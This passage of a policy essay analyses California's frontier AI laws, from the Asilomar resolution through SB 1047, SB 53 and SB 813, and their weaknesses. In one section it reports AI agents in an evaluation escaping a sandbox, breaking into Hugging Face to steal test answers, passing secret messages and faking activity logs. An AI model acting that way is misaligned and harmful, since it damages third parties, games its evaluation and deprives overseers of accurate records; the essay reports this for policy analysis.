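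The survey leaves out monitoring, reporting and consultation to keep the task manageable, although a developer may need all three to notice that an earlier judgment was wrong. It also warns against counting the problems at each stage to judge which stage has the most serious shortcomings. A stage may have few entries because researchers don't yet understand it well enough to say what is missing.

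### Guidance that binds no one

Guidance has little effect on a company that ignores it. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, from the International Center for Future Generations, criticizes the fact that AI developers largely govern themselves and governments mostly rely on voluntary commitments. In industries with mature safety thresholds, inspectors from governments and other outside bodies check compliance at the start and keep checking. An AI company can write its own threshold, test its own model against it and decide what to do about the result.

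Barrett, Newman and their co-authors describe the profile as "soft law", meaning norms that developers have some incentive to follow and that regulators can draw on when they write binding rules. They also hope that if good practice becomes normal, careful companies won't lose out to careless ones. This could work among companies that care about their reputations, but it is least likely to work on a company that has fallen behind and sees a chance to catch up by skipping tests.

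The profile's history shows how much depends on government. It refers developers to an executive order by President Biden that required those with the most powerful models to report red-team results, including from tests of cyberattack capabilities. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the same month version 1.1 came out. Developers who operate in Europe still have legal duties under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and has special obligations for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

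Critics are therefore largely right that the Berkeley guidance is voluntary, but they underrate its use to lawmakers, who can draw on it for thresholds, red-teaming and public reporting when they regulate frontier models. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary in early 2026, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025.

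## California policy from the Asilomar resolution to SB 53

Newman commented on California's AI policy seven years before SB 53, when the state legislature endorsed a set of nonbinding principles. AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers had developed these 23 Asilomar AI Principles together at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The principles cover research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The legislature's resolution, ACR 215, supported them as guiding values for AI development and related public policy. According to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly adopted the resolution on 25 June 2018, and the Senate adopted it by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August.

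In the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), Newman, the institute's AI policy lead, said that AI needed new norms to counteract "dangerous race dynamics" and to promote trust, security and the common good. She thought California's support would help policymakers and researchers build a framework of shared values, and she encouraged other governments to follow. The institute had led the creation of the principles, so it was welcoming support for its own work. It acknowledged that the principles created no enforceable rules.

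A resolution does little to slow a race between companies, since shared values give a company little reason to hold back while its rivals continue. The unanimous vote is also less impressive than it looks, because the resolution required no one to give anything up.

### SB 1047 and the expert report

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener tried to impose legal duties on AI developers with SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used 10²⁶ calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, summarises SB 1047's terms. Before training a model, a developer would have needed safeguards, including the ability to shut the whole system down. The developer would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also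 have had to hire an outside auditor, and a new state board would have overseen the scheme. If a model caused death or damage, the first penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or about $10 million for a $100 million model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its system in a high-risk setting, and he wanted any law to be based on empirical evidence about how AI was developing.

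The demand for evidence was reasonable but partly circular, because the companies held much of the evidence and had no general duty to share it. The objection to regulating by size can't have been decisive, since Newsom signed a law with the same computing threshold a year later. That law differed mainly in requiring much less than SB 1047, so Newman's support for it is not evidence that she had backed the earlier bill.

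After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to prepare a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists Newman as one of 24 reviewers of its 18 March 2025 draft. She was not an author, and the list does not show what she suggested or whether the writers accepted it.

The final version came out on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. Its "trust but verify" approach would let companies use their expertise but require them to publish information and let others check it. It recommended whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation, and a system for reporting harm after release. Bommasani and colleagues also answered Newsom's demand for evidence by interpreting the word broadly, to include simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries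 as well as harm that had already happened. Tobacco companies had known that smoking caused cancer and concealed it, so a government that waited for public proof would have acted too late.

These recommendations resemble parts of the Berkeley standards profile, but they were common ideas by 2025, so the resemblance doesn't show that Newman influenced the report.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second bill became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains, or sets out to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for treating a model as a systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as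 "large" and have most of the duties.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and review it every year. Many companies had already written such frameworks, and the law makes them binding. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally, and describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. Voluntary guidance such as NIST's framework or the Berkeley profile can therefore become part of a legally binding document, although a company can choose how much of it to adopt. The law sets no safety thresholds of its own. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within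 30 days.

All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

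- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

This is much narrower than Newman's idea of AI security, and it leaves most of the harms in her trustworthiness taxonomy, such as discrimination, to other laws.

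Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the disclosure rules, and it requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue.

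Legislators weakened several of these provisions shortly before the final vote. The comparison below uses the September analysis and the committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Provision | Version the committee approved in July 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
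| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable unless a test was designed to provoke it | Same, but only if it also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
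| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

One change went the other way. The July version counted a risk as catastrophic only above 100 deaths or serious injuries.

### Newman's argument for the law

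Newman argued briefly for SB 53 after the legislature had passed it, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, she said that by building on companies' voluntary commitments, the bill would "produce public information that helps surface signs of threats in a timely manner". According to the release, she spoke in a personal capacity, not for the University of California, which registered its own support for the bill.

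Newman supported the weaker, final version of SB 53, after legislators had removed the audits. The guidance she co-wrote at Berkeley recommends audits, but a person can want them and still prefer a law without them to no law. She predicted only that SB 53 would produce information, not that it would make models safe.

A law based on voluntary commitments has a clear advantage over the commitments alone, which companies can abandon when they become expensive. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that without a law, competition would give companies a growing incentive to cut their safety and disclosure programmes. This worry was realistic, as KQED's coverage of a 2026 hacking incident cited a recent Future of Life Institute warning that many frontier companies were quietly retreating from their safety commitments. SB 53 still allows a company to retreat, but the company must do so publicly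 and give a reason.

The weakness is that each company decides what it has promised. In Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, described the bill as based on developers defining their own protocols, publishing them, and then having to follow them. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, because a demanding one carries more legal risk.

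In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an allegation by a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that OpenAI had broken the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. According to the group, the model reached that risk level, but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. An outsider could make this allegation, whether or not it was right, only because OpenAI had published its commitment, which supports Newman's point about public information. But it took a watchdog group, which can't inspect a company's servers, to raise the matter.

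The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

Whistleblowers are a weak substitute for inspectors under SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who doesn't work on safety but happens to find a hidden test result may not be covered. The law also leaves out external red-teamers and auditors, who are among the people most likely to find such a result.

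### Objections from business groups

Other critics thought the law was too demanding. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. They argued that the law should regulate models based on their risk, not the size of their developer, and pointed to DeepSeek, a relatively small Chinese company with influential models. The California report also cautions against generic thresholds based on the developer. Their point is a good one, but under SB 53 a developer with little revenue still has to report incidents if it passes the computing threshold. The bigger gap is that the law doesn't cover dangerous models trained with less computing power, regardless of who develops them.

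By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It can propose criteria based on what models can do. Only the legislature can make the changes, although an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

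The business groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and said that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. These complaints are less convincing, because the fine depends on how serious the violation is, with $1 million as the maximum, and a developer can amend its report as it learns more. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, with a 72-hour deadline. The groups' concern about secrecy was more convincing, because a state office that collects summaries of companies' most serious internal risks becomes a target for spies.

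SB 53 deals with that danger partly by keeping information from the public. Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027. Newman's phrase "public information" therefore describes the frameworks and model reports much better than it does the incident reports, which are the most likely source of early warnings.

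### The Hugging Face hack

The most important test so far came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model exploited an unknown software flaw to get online. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to OpenAI's evaluation. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

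At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack did not meet the threshold for reporting under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had already explained why it might not. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it has conditions, all of which must hold:

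1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July it was unclear whether the agents had hidden what they were doing.
2. This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. That was arguably true, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
3. The incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. This was the hardest to show, because the hack caused limited financial damage and was a long way from 50 deaths.

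The first condition later became easier to meet. In August, investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But this also shows a flaw in the rule, because a company may need a long investigation to find out whether an incident qualifies, while Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are meant to start producing that information.

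The July 2025 wording would have been more likely to cover the hack. It included a loss of control that caused financial damage, even if nobody was injured, and it covered deception whether or not that deception demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident too. He was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, but mandatory audits would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a right to investigate. The investigators had only the access OpenAI allowed. They could examine 18 days of activity, although the company had detected irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.

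Newman's prediction held up poorly in this case. The hack was the kind of warning sign she had hoped the law would reveal, but the public learned of it from the companies involved, about two months after OpenAI first noticed something odd. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, which SB 53 did not cover either. Her argument fails here mainly because legislators defined an incident too narrowly. A broader definition would still fit her idea of a law that builds on companies' own commitments.

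OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, then asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### The outcomes hearing

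On 27 October 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held a hearing on the outcomes of SB 53. In *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, Leathley (2026) reports that members questioned executives and experts about cases where companies had lost control of AI agents. Bauer-Kahan said it was not acceptable to release models "into the wild" and then accept the consequences. She promised a comprehensive package of bills in the next session.

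The hearing came about two months before the first official figures on incidents and whistleblower reports were due, so it was too early to count the law's results. It is also not clear how many companies obey the law, and in August Bauer-Kahan had said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying. A low number of incident reports in January could mean that little had gone wrong, or that the definition of an incident excluded most of what had.

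*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November with Scott Singer as lead writer, assesses SB 53 more favourably. It presents the law as a first step that generates evidence for later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and Cuéllar had helped lead the 2025 California report, so they were partly judging their own idea. They and their co-authors still conclude that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. Supporters and critics of the law now largely agree on these two gaps.

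### SB 813 and independent verification

Newsom signed another law, SB 813, in 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", which will assess AI systems and models. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, these bodies must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee the scheme and convene working groups to identify safety standards.

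Because the scheme is voluntary, a company with something to hide can choose not to hire a verifier, so the gap that ARI identified remains. SB 813 could still help an auditing profession develop. Legislators delayed the audits planned under SB 53 until 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors. Much will depend on how independent the verifiers are in practice. The METR and Redwood investigators did not work for OpenAI, but OpenAI still decided which questions they could ask.

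Legislators soon proposed going further. On 7 December 2026 they introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that another proposal, the Assure Act, would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. The act's third-party auditors would restore the outside audits that legislators cut from SB 53 in September 2025.
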